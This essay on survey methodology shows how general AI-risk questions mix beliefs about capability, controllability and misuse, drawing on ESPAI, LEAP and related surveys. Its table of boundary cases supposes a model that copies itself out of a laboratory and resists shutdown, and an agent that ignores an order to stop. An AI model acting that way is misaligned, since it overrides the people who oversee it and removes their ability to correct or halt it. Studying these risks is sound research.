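# Separating beliefs about capability, controllability and misuse in surveys of AI attitudes

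## What the three beliefs are and why one risk figure hides them

Surveys of attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) ask researchers, forecasters or the general public what they expect from the technology and how worried they are about it. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies from 2014 to 2023. A common item is the general risk question, which asks for one overall judgement of AI's danger without naming how the harm comes about. Whether the answer is a probability or a tick beside "very concerned", the respondent has to draw on at least three beliefs: how capable AI will become, whether people can control it, and who will use it to do harm. Two people can disagree about all three and still give the same answer.

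AI researchers call the single figure p(doom), the probability that AI ends in disaster. In 2026 it reached a much larger audience. In a post that drew over 110 million views, Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. In *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Axios listed this estimate alongside older ones: 10% to 20% for extinction from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, as much as 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly".

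These four figures don't all measure the same thing. Hubinger's has a ten-year limit, Hinton's as quoted has none, and Amodei's outcome need not be extinction. Even Hubinger's figure alone is consistent with very different beliefs. If he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is nearly certain to arrive within the decade, then "just over 10%" implies that people will probably survive it. If he gives its arrival a 15% chance, the same figure implies that it would kill everyone about two times in three if it did arrive. He added that Anthropic has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, which suggests that his worry is about control, but people quote the figure without that remark.

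### The three beliefs

A respondent's **capability belief** is what they expect AI systems to be able to do, and by when. An example is the belief that by 2045 machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Someone can believe this and also believe that people will control such machines without much trouble and that nobody will use them for mass killing.

**Controllability belief** is whether a respondent expects people to be able to direct, correct and stop AI systems of a given capability. An example is "If machines ever outdid people at everything, nobody could reliably stop them." A person can consistently agree with this while expecting no such machines this century and no serious crime with weaker ones. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in 2026, expressed a belief of this type when he wrote that he expects a permanent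 loss of control if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment. (Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend.) He did not say there how likely it is that anyone will build it.

The phrase "of a given capability" is important because most people would find it easier to switch off a chatbot than a system that can outplan them. If a question asks only whether "AI" is controllable, each respondent assumes a level of capability based on their own beliefs, and the answers again mix beliefs about capability with beliefs about controllability.

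**Misuse belief** is whether a respondent expects particular people or organisations to use AI deliberately to cause harm. Someone who holds it might agree that "Within ten years some government or criminal group will use AI to kill thousands of people." They can believe this while also thinking that AI has nearly stopped improving and does exactly what its operators tell it. Obedient AI is even more useful to a criminal, since a tool that nobody can direct makes a poor weapon. Better control can therefore make a respondent less worried about runaway AI and more worried about the people who own it.

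All three beliefs are what social scientists call constructs. Dreksler and colleagues define a construct as an abstract characteristic, such as trust, that a researcher cannot observe directly and has to measure through specific questions or indicators. A survey designer therefore cannot assume that answers to a question containing the word "capability" or "misuse" reflect the belief of that name.

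### Two people who both answer 5%

Two survey respondents can report the same risk of catastrophe while holding different beliefs about AI. Suppose respondent A sees a 10% chance that very capable AI will arrive and a 50% chance of catastrophe if it does, while respondent B sees a 50% chance that it will arrive and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. If both have the same size of catastrophe in mind and the chance of one without such AI is negligible, each multiplies the two figures and reports a 5% risk.

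The rule behind the arithmetic is the law of total probability. In words: the probability of an outcome is its probability in each possible situation, weighted by how probable that situation is, and added up. With C for catastrophe and V for the arrival of very capable AI,

P(C) = P(V) × P(C | V) + P(not V) × P(C | not V)

where the upright bar means "given that". For A this comes to 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.05, and for B to 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0 = 0.05.

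If very capable AI arrives, P(V) becomes 1 for both of them, so A's figure rises to 50% and B's to 10%. Neither has changed their mind about how dangerous such AI is. They already disagreed about that when both put the risk at 5%, but the matching figures didn't show it.

Less dramatic news also changes their totals by different amounts. If an impressive new model leads each of them to add ten percentage points to the chance of very capable AI, A's total risk estimate rises from 5% to 10%, but B's rises only from 5% to 6%. If a new safety technique instead leads each of them to subtract ten points from the danger once such AI exists, A's total falls from 5% to 4% and B's from 5% to zero. A researcher who saw only the totals might report that A is excitable about progress and B is easily reassured, even though both made the same revisions.

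Under the same simplification, an answer of 5% is consistent with any two parts that multiply to 0.05, from certain arrival with a 5% chance of catastrophe to a 5% chance of arrival with certain catastrophe. The researcher can rule out only values below 5% for either part.

Setting the last term to zero is not always safe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 even if capabilities progressed slowly. Using 2% instead raises A's total to 6.8% and B's to 6%, which are still close enough that a survey could miss the difference.

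P(C | V) is also a mixture, because it includes both loss of control and misuse. Suppose 40 of A's 50 points stand for people losing control of the system and 10 for somebody using it as a weapon, with no overlap between the two. A third respondent might give the same answers as A, 10% on the general question and 50% on the follow-up, but assign 10 points to loss of control and 40 to weapons. The two would probably still want different policies. A would want more research on correcting AI systems, and the third respondent would want tighter limits on who can get hold of them.

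Some evidence suggests that real experts differ in the way A and B do, though it concerns the economy rather than catastrophe. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) traced expert disagreement mainly to beliefs about what highly capable AI would do, and less to beliefs about how fast it is coming.

### Who answers the large surveys

Three projects have asked about these matters at length, and they draw on quite different people.

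AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, surveying researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which was sent to authors from six venues at 18,459 working addresses and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, so most results rest on far fewer than 2,778 answers. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress. AI Impacts explains in its *FAQ* on the method that it left out any mention of risk so that worried researchers would have no special reason to reply. This was sensible, though some recipients will have recognised the organisers' names.

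From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores probability forecasts, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Experts and superforecasters (people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) estimated risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. Bridget Williams, writing with the Institute, counts 169 forecasters, split about evenly between the two groups. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion changed neither group's estimates much. The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers discussing the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted the finding that about 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters,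 had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in such risks. According to the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, participants underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so most.

The Institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed the same people roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public. The experts are computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. Of the 4,013 people in the expanded sampling frame, 280 (about 7%) completed at least one survey. The rate was nearly 11% among policy researchers but only 3.5% among people in industry. The total of 339 is higher than 280 presumably because it includes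 people whom other invitees recommended. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of the target group and 28% of those who answered. Murphy and colleagues gave their answers less weight and saw no meaningful change in the overall results. This weighting corrects the mix of affiliations but not any difference in outlook between, for example, the economists who replied and those who did not.

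None of this work on sampling helps with the 5% problem. Even if every AI researcher answered a general risk question, A and B would still look alike.

### Confounding, double-barrelled questions and honest correlation

Confounding occurs when a difference in answers seems to reflect one belief but another belief wholly or partly causes it. ESPAI offers a possible case. AI Impacts found that respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave higher median probabilities of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. Grace and colleagues report that the same group also expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, 11 years sooner than everyone else. The group may therefore have given higher risk figures because they put more weight on a future in which control gets difficult, not because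 they have less faith in human control. Published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right. An analyst would have to compare people who share a capability belief, or ask for the risk on the assumption that HLMI exists.

A double-barrelled question makes two claims but allows only one answer, as in "AI will overtake human intelligence and escape our control: agree or disagree?" Someone who disagrees may doubt the overtaking, the escape or both. An editor can spot this fault by reading the question and fix it by splitting the question in two. Confounding is harder to catch because it can arise even when a question makes a single, clear claim. Double-barrelled wording does not explain the regional gap in answers to the ESPAI extinction questions in the example above.

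Even a question about a single scenario can combine different beliefs. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. One was dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, and 73% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for it. A respondent might be concerned because they think the scenario is likely or because they think it would be disastrous, and the researchers say their results cannot separate the two reasons.

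The beliefs can be correlated even when the questionnaire is sound. Somebody who expects very powerful AI soon may have good reason to expect trouble controlling it, since more powerful systems are plausibly harder to control and a short timetable leaves less time to learn how. Separate, clear questions would still show these two beliefs going together. A general outlook can have the same effect. In the XPT, people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Perhaps they see the world as fragile, or perhaps they are more willing to give large percentages; the correlation fits both explanations. A designer can measure each belief with its own question and then report how closely the answers move together. Forcing the correlation to zero would discard real information about the respondents.

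### Hard cases at the boundaries

The definitions have to work for awkward examples, because respondents will think of them. Researchers can classify most of these by asking whether anyone intended the harm and whether whoever was running the system could still direct, correct and stop it.

| Case | Did anyone intend the harm? | Could those running it still direct and stop it? | Belief it bears on |
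|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals steal a model and attack hospitals with it | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| A model copies itself out of a laboratory and resists shutdown | No | No | Controllability |
| An agent carries out the fraud that its user ordered | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| The agent goes far beyond the fraud and ignores an order to stop | Yes, at first | No | Both |
| An operator removes safeguards to save money, and the system evades correction | No | No | Controllability |
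| An operator removes safeguards in order to attack someone | Yes | Yes | Misuse |
| A program misjudges the load on a power grid, and engineers switch it off after the blackout | No | Yes | Neither |

The stolen model is the hardest case to classify. Its developer can no longer switch off the copy, which a respondent could reasonably describe as losing control of AI, but the model still follows the thieves' orders. Whether this counts as a loss of control depends on whose control the question is about, so the wording has to specify the developer, the operator or the authorities.

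The agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) with a malicious user is a similar case. If its developer trained it to refuse such requests, the training has failed, and from the developer's side this is a failure to direct the system. The case still belongs under misuse because the harm began with a person's purpose. But one respondent may expect a lot of misuse because they think there are many criminals, and another because they think developers cannot make AI systems refuse reliably. A follow-up question about safeguards would distinguish the two.

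How to classify the operator who strips out safeguards depends on the operator's motive and on what the system then does. If a question mentions only "removing safety features", some respondents will think of saboteurs and others of managers in a hurry. The word "misuse" is similarly ambiguous in military cases. An army that uses an autonomous weapon against enemy soldiers intends harm, but many respondents would call that use, not misuse. It is safer for a question to describe the act and who does it.

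The power-grid case is an ordinary accident, because the program was wrong, nobody meant any harm, and the engineers could stop it. Forecasters take such accidents seriously. In the ninth round of LEAP, in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave it 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often named errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as a cause, along with cyberattacks. Military systems came next, and deliberate weaponisation of AI ranked lower, level with transport accidents. The threshold is far below extinction, and the ranking might change for larger disasters. The categories also don't match the three beliefs. Most cyberattacks are deliberate, so counting only "weaponisation"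 as misuse would understate how much misuse these forecasters expect.

AI can also harm society gradually, without any single identifiable event. In ESPAI, 71% of respondents thought that AI worsening economic inequality, by disproportionately benefiting certain individuals, deserved substantial or extreme concern. This can happen even if every system does what its owner wants and no owner intends harm. A respondent worried about inequality can therefore answer "very concerned" to a general risk question without expecting runaway machines or malicious users, so a questionnaire that asks about causes needs separate options for accidents and gradual harm.

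## Checking what a general question about AI risk measures

Readers of a published survey usually have the question wording and the totals, but can't ask respondents what they had in mind. They can still do a useful audit from the wording alone. The first step is to list every claim that a high answer commits the respondent to. The second is to work out which different beliefs could lead two people to the same answer, and to describe those people in enough detail that a colleague could argue about them.

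The main extinction question in ESPAI is a good place to start, since it produced one of the most quoted figures in the field. Respondents gave the probability of "future AI advances" causing human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Someone who answers 60% thinks it more likely than not that all of the following are true:

- AI will become capable enough to bring such an outcome about. The question sets no level of capability and no date.
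- Some route leads from that capability to disaster, whether it is loss of control, misuse, an accident or a slow handover of decisions to machines.
- Nobody blocks that route in time.
- Humanity dies out, or loses power about as badly as if it had, and never recovers.
- AI counts as the cause. If two countries fight a nuclear war over computer chips, respondents have to decide for themselves whether AI caused it.

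A low answer can come from doubting any one of these claims. One person may say 1% because they expect progress to stall, and another because they think a few people would survive anything. High answers are also ambiguous, because any one of several routes could lead to disaster. A respondent who fears runaway systems and one who fears a dictator with perfectly obedient systems can both answer 60%. To interpret any general risk figure, readers therefore need to know which claim people with low answers doubt and which route people with high answers expect.

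### ESPAI's three extinction wordings

AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of this question, chosen at random. The outcome is the same in all of them, but the cause or the time limit differs. Grace and colleagues report these results for 2023:

| Version | Cause named | Time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points |
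| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points |
| 100-year | "future AI advances" | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points |

The control version adds the claim that people cannot control advanced AI, and it leaves out harm by people who can. Its probability therefore cannot be higher than that of the broad version, because if losing control of AI wipes out humanity, then AI advances have wiped out humanity. The 100-year version also narrows the question, by adding a time limit, and its mean was slightly lower than the broad version's, but the control version's mean was higher.

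A gap of 3.2 points between two random groups could be luck. The standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that random assignment would produce by itself, follows from the standard deviations and the group sizes:

√(23² / 1,321 + 26² / 661) = √(0.40 + 1.02) ≈ 1.2 points

The gap is about 2.7 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce one this large in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The true difference is probably between about 0.9 and 5.5 points. In 2022 the control version also had the higher mean of the same two versions, 20.5% compared with 15.7%. Only 162 and 149 people answered them, so the 4.8-point gap had a standard error of about 2.7 points and would not have been convincing alone. The 1.8-point gap between the broad and 100-year versions in 2023 could easily be due to chance.

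Random assignment makes it unlikely that different kinds of people answered the two versions, beyond the chance differences the standard error already allows for. Few people skipped the questions they saw, and AI Impacts puts the average answer rate at 96%.

Rounding explains the difference in medians better than the difference in means. People asked for a probability tend to write 5, 10 or 20, and rarely 7. Across the three versions, the share of respondents who answered 10% or more ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%. The 51.4% must come from the control version, the only one with a median of 10%. If two in every hundred of its respondents had written 5% instead of 10%, its median would have dropped below 10%, most likely to 5%. The difference in medians is therefore weak evidence that mentioning control doubles the perceived risk. The gap in means is harder to attribute to rounding, since both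 groups had the same round numbers to choose from.

The remaining explanation is the wording, since naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. A busy researcher who reads "AI advances" has to think of a way they could cause extinction and may not get far, whereas the control version supplies one. This is probably the main explanation, but the phrase "human inability to control" also treats the inability as a fact. Some respondents may have taken it for granted and judged only how likely it was to lead to extinction, which is a different probability and usually a higher one. The published totals are not enough to separate the two explanations. Interviews might be, if interviewers asked people to restate the question in their own words before answering it.

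Whatever the cause, the two versions do not divide the risk into parts. The control figure is 3.2 points higher than the broad figure, so subtracting it from the broad figure does not give the risk from everything other than loss of control, including misuse.

AI Impacts defends its headline figure with an argument that has the same problem. AI Impacts reasons that if some respondents put at least 5% on a narrow version of the danger, the whole group must put at least 5% on the danger in general. By that reasoning, the control version's median of 10% would mean that the group puts at least 10% on the danger in general, yet the people who answered the general question gave 5%. The claim of "at least 5%" still holds, but only because of the answers to the general question itself.

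Press coverage can add claims that were not in the question behind a figure. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opened by linking the 5% to AI becoming "uncontrollable" and wiping out humanity. The 5% comes from the two versions of the question that never mention control, while the version that does produced a figure of 10%. Gizmodo also left disempowerment out of the outcome. A reader would take the 5% as a belief about controllability, but answers from respondents who were thinking of terrorists with an engineered virus would count toward it equally.

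Reusing a question does not guarantee a fair comparison either. The organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted ESPAI's broad version for their audience, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% in ESPAI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) gives several reasons for the gap. The audience had chosen to come and was a different population from ESPAI's, people picked from ranges of percentages instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years. The organisers had also added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", which may be enough to change the question. If a respondent takes it to mean that nobody slows or regulates AI, then the question already assumes that "nobody blocks that route in time" instead of leaving the respondent to estimate it. With so many changes at once, nobody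 can say how much of the 34-point gap comes from any one of them.

### Extinction, disempowerment and "extremely bad"

Surveys use "extinction", "disempowerment" and "extremely bad" almost interchangeably, but the terms mean different things. Extinction means that no humans are left. Disempowerment means that people are alive but no longer decide what happens to them. "Extremely bad" rates an outcome and leaves respondents to imagine the events that lead to that rating.

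Suppose a government uses obedient AI to rule the world forever. Humanity has not gone extinct, and it has arguably not lost power, since a few humans hold all of it. Most people would still call this outcome extremely bad. A respondent whose main fear is tyranny could therefore give a low probability for extinction or disempowerment but a high one for extremely bad outcomes, and the difference would come from a belief about misuse.

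ESPAI's respondents also answered a question that assumes HLMI exists and lists "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as one of five outcomes. The median probability for that outcome was 5%. Because the answers about extinction were similar, Grace and colleagues suggest that most of what people meant by "extremely bad" was extinction or comparable disempowerment. The means fit that interpretation less well, at 9% for the looser "extremely bad" outcome and 16.2% for the broad extinction question. This may be because respondents had to divide 100 points among all five outcomes.

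Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, lists this vagueness among the survey's real weaknesses. Writing for AI Impacts, she explains that she chose a phrase broader than "extinction" to include futures that would effectively end humanity, so nobody knows how much of the probability stands for literal extinction. Grace sees some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents wrote in about other outcomes. She adds that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind. If she is right, changing only the outcome in a question may also change which of the three beliefs respondents draw on.

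Specialists can give very different answers to the same question about existential risk. In a small survey from February 2026, the organisers of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees how probable human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34% and the range was 5% to 95%. The attendees work on such risks, so the median should not be taken as the view of AI researchers in general.

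The attendees' comments are more useful than their average answer. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not call a future disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if today's kind of human no longer existed. A third asked how much control most people have over their own lives now. Two people who answer 10% and 40% may expect the same events and disagree about what to call them.

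The question also did not mention AI. One attendee attributed most of their probability to the after-effects of technological progress, such as nuclear war following a collapse of civilisation. The first step of an audit would reveal this problem, because someone could give a high answer to the summit question without believing anything in particular about AI.

Attendees also said where the field should put more of its resources. Of the 59, 43 wanted more or much more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power, but the average answer on takeover by misaligned AI leaned slightly towards less. Attendees who put even odds on AI being able to do over 90% of 2025's jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who put even odds on a later date leaned clearly towards less. These answers don't measure how likely attendees thought either route was, since a person can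 think misaligned AI is the greatest danger and also think it already gets enough resources. But they suggest that beliefs about capability affect what people want done about control, which a reader could not have learned from the 25% figure.

### How much concern a scenario deserves

ESPAI's ratings of concern about eleven scenarios are more specific. Grace and colleagues collected them from 1,345 researchers and asked about the next thirty years. The share choosing "substantial" or "extreme" was highest for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, at 86%, followed by large-scale manipulation of public opinion at 79%. It was 73% for both dangerous groups making powerful tools and authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and slightly lower for worsening inequality. For every scenario, more than 30% of researchers chose one of these two ratings.

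An answer of "extreme concern" combines different claims from a probability estimate: that the scenario could happen within thirty years, that it would do serious harm, and that it deserves attention. The answer scale doesn't record these claims separately, so Grace and colleagues could not tell "likely" from "disastrous". For example, one researcher might regard deepfakes as a certainty and a moderate nuisance to democracy, while another might give an engineered pandemic a 1% chance and expect it to kill millions if it happens. Both might tick "substantial" for their scenario.

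The order of the list therefore doesn't mean that researchers consider false information worse than engineered viruses. Deepfakes already existed in 2023, so likelihood may account for much of that 86%, but this is a guess.

Unlike the general question, the items about "authoritarian rulers" and "dangerous groups" name who would do the harm, so a high rating is at least about misuse. The false-information item is less clear, because people and chatbots also spread falsehoods without meaning to. Answers to even the clearest item also depend on beliefs about capability. Someone who doubts that AI will ever be much help in making a virus may choose "a little" concern, even if they think many people would want to make one. A researcher could easily misread that answer as a belief that few people would try.

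The simplest fix is to ask respondents how likely each scenario is within thirty years and, separately, how bad it would be if it happened. This turns eleven items into twenty-two, which is a lot for a survey that also covers other topics. A designer could instead give each respondent four or five scenarios chosen at random and still get both answers for all eleven across the sample.

### Why people reject a statement about extinction risk

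Low answers need the same scrutiny, and for one widely used item there is direct evidence of why people give them. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. Anyone who agrees accepts that AI could cause extinction, that people can reduce the risk, and that doing so belongs alongside nuclear war as a global priority. Someone who disagrees could be rejecting any of these claims.

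To find out which, the organisation asked 1,101 new American respondents whether they agreed with the statement and why, then sorted the comments of the 342 who disagreed. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* gives the share of those comments that mentioned each reason. The last column of the table relates the reasons to the three beliefs.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of comments | What it concerns |
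|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Ranking of problems |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | The outcome, often with no reason given |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Mostly capability |
| People will control AI | 8.8% | Controllability |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | None of the three |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% | Mostly capability |
| The fear is science fiction | 2.9% | Unclear |
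| AI has no physical body | 0.6% | Capability |

The most common reason has little to do with AI. Many people objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and others put climate change first. These respondents might still think AI is quite dangerous and support strict rules for it. At most 27% of the comments gave reasons related to capability (some comments gave more than one reason), and about 9% expressed trust in human control. Several people in the "not capable" group argued that AI has no consciousness or emotions, which is a belief about what AI is and has little bearing on which tasks it will be able to do.

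Misuse has no row of its own, but it appears in the comments. One respondent thought that governments using the technology on their own people were a much greater danger than any rogue AI. In the totals, that person counts as rejecting a warning about AI.

The age difference shows how confounding could arise. Among those who disagreed, 43.3% of the younger half mentioned other priorities, compared with 27.8% of the older half. If another survey found young people more inclined to reject the statement, an analyst might mistake greater fear of climate change for less fear of AI.

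These percentages come from a fairly small group recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. The researchers did not weight the group to match the population, and they did not analyse the comments of people who agreed. David Moss, who wrote up the study, also warns that people may invent reasons after the fact. Someone who wrote "humans will always have the ability to program AI" might still disagree with the survey statement after giving up that belief. The study shows that people give many different reasons for the same answer, but it is weaker evidence of which reasons led them to it.

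In the discussion under the post, Moss raised a related problem with a Monmouth University poll from early 2023, in which 55% of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. He objected that asking how worried people are mixes a feeling with a belief about what will happen. A calm person and an anxious one can make the same forecast but report different levels of worry. His team therefore asked about worry and probability separately. Anyone auditing a question should note which of the two it measures before comparing the answers with those from other surveys.

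### The dispute over ESPAI's risk figures

Some AI researchers have objected to ESPAI's extinction questions on similar grounds. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, said he regretted taking part. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, the imagined AI's capabilities or a time frame. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer them. He thought they reflected the perspective of people already convinced of the danger, and he wanted careful analysis of particular risks instead of a survey about how much to worry.

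Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That is a fair reason to ask. Before such surveys, a sceptic could claim that nobody who worked on AI took the idea seriously, which is very hard to maintain given a median of 5% among thousands of researchers. But her reply does not answer van Erven's objection, because a government deciding whether to fund alignment research or efforts to keep models away from terrorists would learn almost nothing from the 5%.

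Scientific American also noted that organisations linked to effective altruism had helped to fund the group, and some researchers suggested that the movement had influenced how the survey framed its questions about existential risk. Worried researchers may also have been more likely to reply, but AI Impacts has good evidence against this. Respondents who had given little or very little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. Half of all respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction, and about 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have quit in protest.

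Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that the survey attracted junior people with less email to deal with. She was partly right. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), authors with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely as the average invitee to take part. But those who did take part gave similar answers, with 59% giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 57.8% of all respondents. As Mitchell also pointed out, AI Impacts did not invite authors from the main AI ethics conferences, so comparing groups of invitees can't show what those authors would have said.

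A survey can avoid suggesting a mechanism by letting respondents supply their own. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. It answers the question in its title with "our survey suggests not". This is consistent with ESPAI, since a researcher can put 5% on extinction and still worry most about misinformation because it is already happening. An open question can't replace a probability question, or the reverse, because the first measures which danger comes to mind first and the second measures how likely respondents think a particular danger is.

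Newer ESPAI figures are probably available. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results of the 2024 round were coming soon, and the group's website has since carried AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, which most likely reports that round. Anyone quoting a current median should check it there before reusing the 5%. AI Impacts keeps its questions almost identical between rounds, so a new median for the broad version would still combine every route to disaster.

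## Asking how capable AI will become

Beliefs about capability are the easiest of the three to check, because in time everyone can see what AI systems can do, but they are still hard to ask about. Two questions in ESPAI describe almost the same event, yet respondents' forecasts for them differ by 69 years.

Before writing a capability question, a designer has to decide how well AI must perform, by what date, whether the question concerns what AI can do or what people will do with it, and how to judge later whether it happened. "When will AI reach human level?" specifies none of these. One respondent may think of an average adult and another of a Nobel laureate, and a system that writes as well as people do may be very bad at plumbing. Price also matters, since accountants would keep their jobs if a machine that could do their work cost a thousand times their salary. The definition of HLMI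 specifies the performance level, the range of tasks and the cost by requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Surveys need to separate feasibility from adoption, because adoption also depends on law, custom and what customers want. In its questions about single tasks, ESPAI counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not the laboratory would choose to. LEAP also asks about adoption. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the project's announcement, the median expert expected autonomous vehicles to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips by 2030, while the public expected 12%. The public may have less faith in the cars, or may think that cities will be slow to license them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*,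 the forecaster compares capability to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because companies have to deal with one regulation after another, city by city. Readers could easily mistake his low forecast for 2027 for doubt about the technology.

A question that meets all four requirements might look like this:

> What is the probability that, by 31 December 2035, an AI system working without human help will be able to complete at least 80% of the software projects that take a skilled engineer one month, for no more than the engineer's pay? Unreleased systems count. Five independent engineers will test the leading systems and decide whether any qualifies.

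The last two sentences conflict, since engineers can't test a system that its developer keeps private. Counting only systems on sale would solve that problem, but then the answer would also depend on whether developers choose to sell. A survey designer has to accept one of these faults and should state which one.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

In 2023, 1,714 ESPAI respondents answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered one about the "full automation of labor". Grace and colleagues defined full automation as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In both definitions, they told respondents to think about feasibility and to ignore anything where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

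| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour (every occupation) | 2037 | 2116 |

To get these dates, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the three pairs of a year and a probability that each respondent gave, then averaged the curves. The average HLMI curve reaches 50% in 2047.

Respondents in the 2016 and 2022 rounds also put full automation of occupations more than sixty years after HLMI, so the gap is not limited to one sample. But full automation should arrive no later than HLMI, because an occupation seems to be a set of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation.

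Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. One is that respondents may not accept that an occupation is only a set of tasks. A head teacher, for example, also answers to parents for the whole school, and it is debatable whether that is a task.

The HLMI question also told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", but the question about labour did not. Some respondents may therefore have allowed for wars and collapses only in their labour forecasts. Respondents would have to be very pessimistic for this to explain the whole gap. Suppose that HLMI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2116 if science continues, and that a major disruption would delay full automation until after that date. To give full automation a 50% chance by 2116, respondents would have to put the chance of such a disruption at about 44%.

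The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common choices were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in science. The HLMI question did not follow questions like these. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all occupations.

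When the researchers tested the questions, they saw signs of two further misreadings. People may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", and they may take full automation to mean that employers have replaced their staff, despite the instruction. People who make the second mistake would be answering a question about adoption rather than capability. If this is common, telling people to "think feasibility, not adoption" is not enough, and the question should include an example, such as surgery that a machine could do better but that the law still requires a human to perform.

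A third estimate is much closer to the HLMI date. In the journal version of the study, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area had moved towards human level since they began working in it, then projected that pace forward. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This is weak support for the HLMI date, because the method ignores any acceleration and human level in one research area is less than HLMI.

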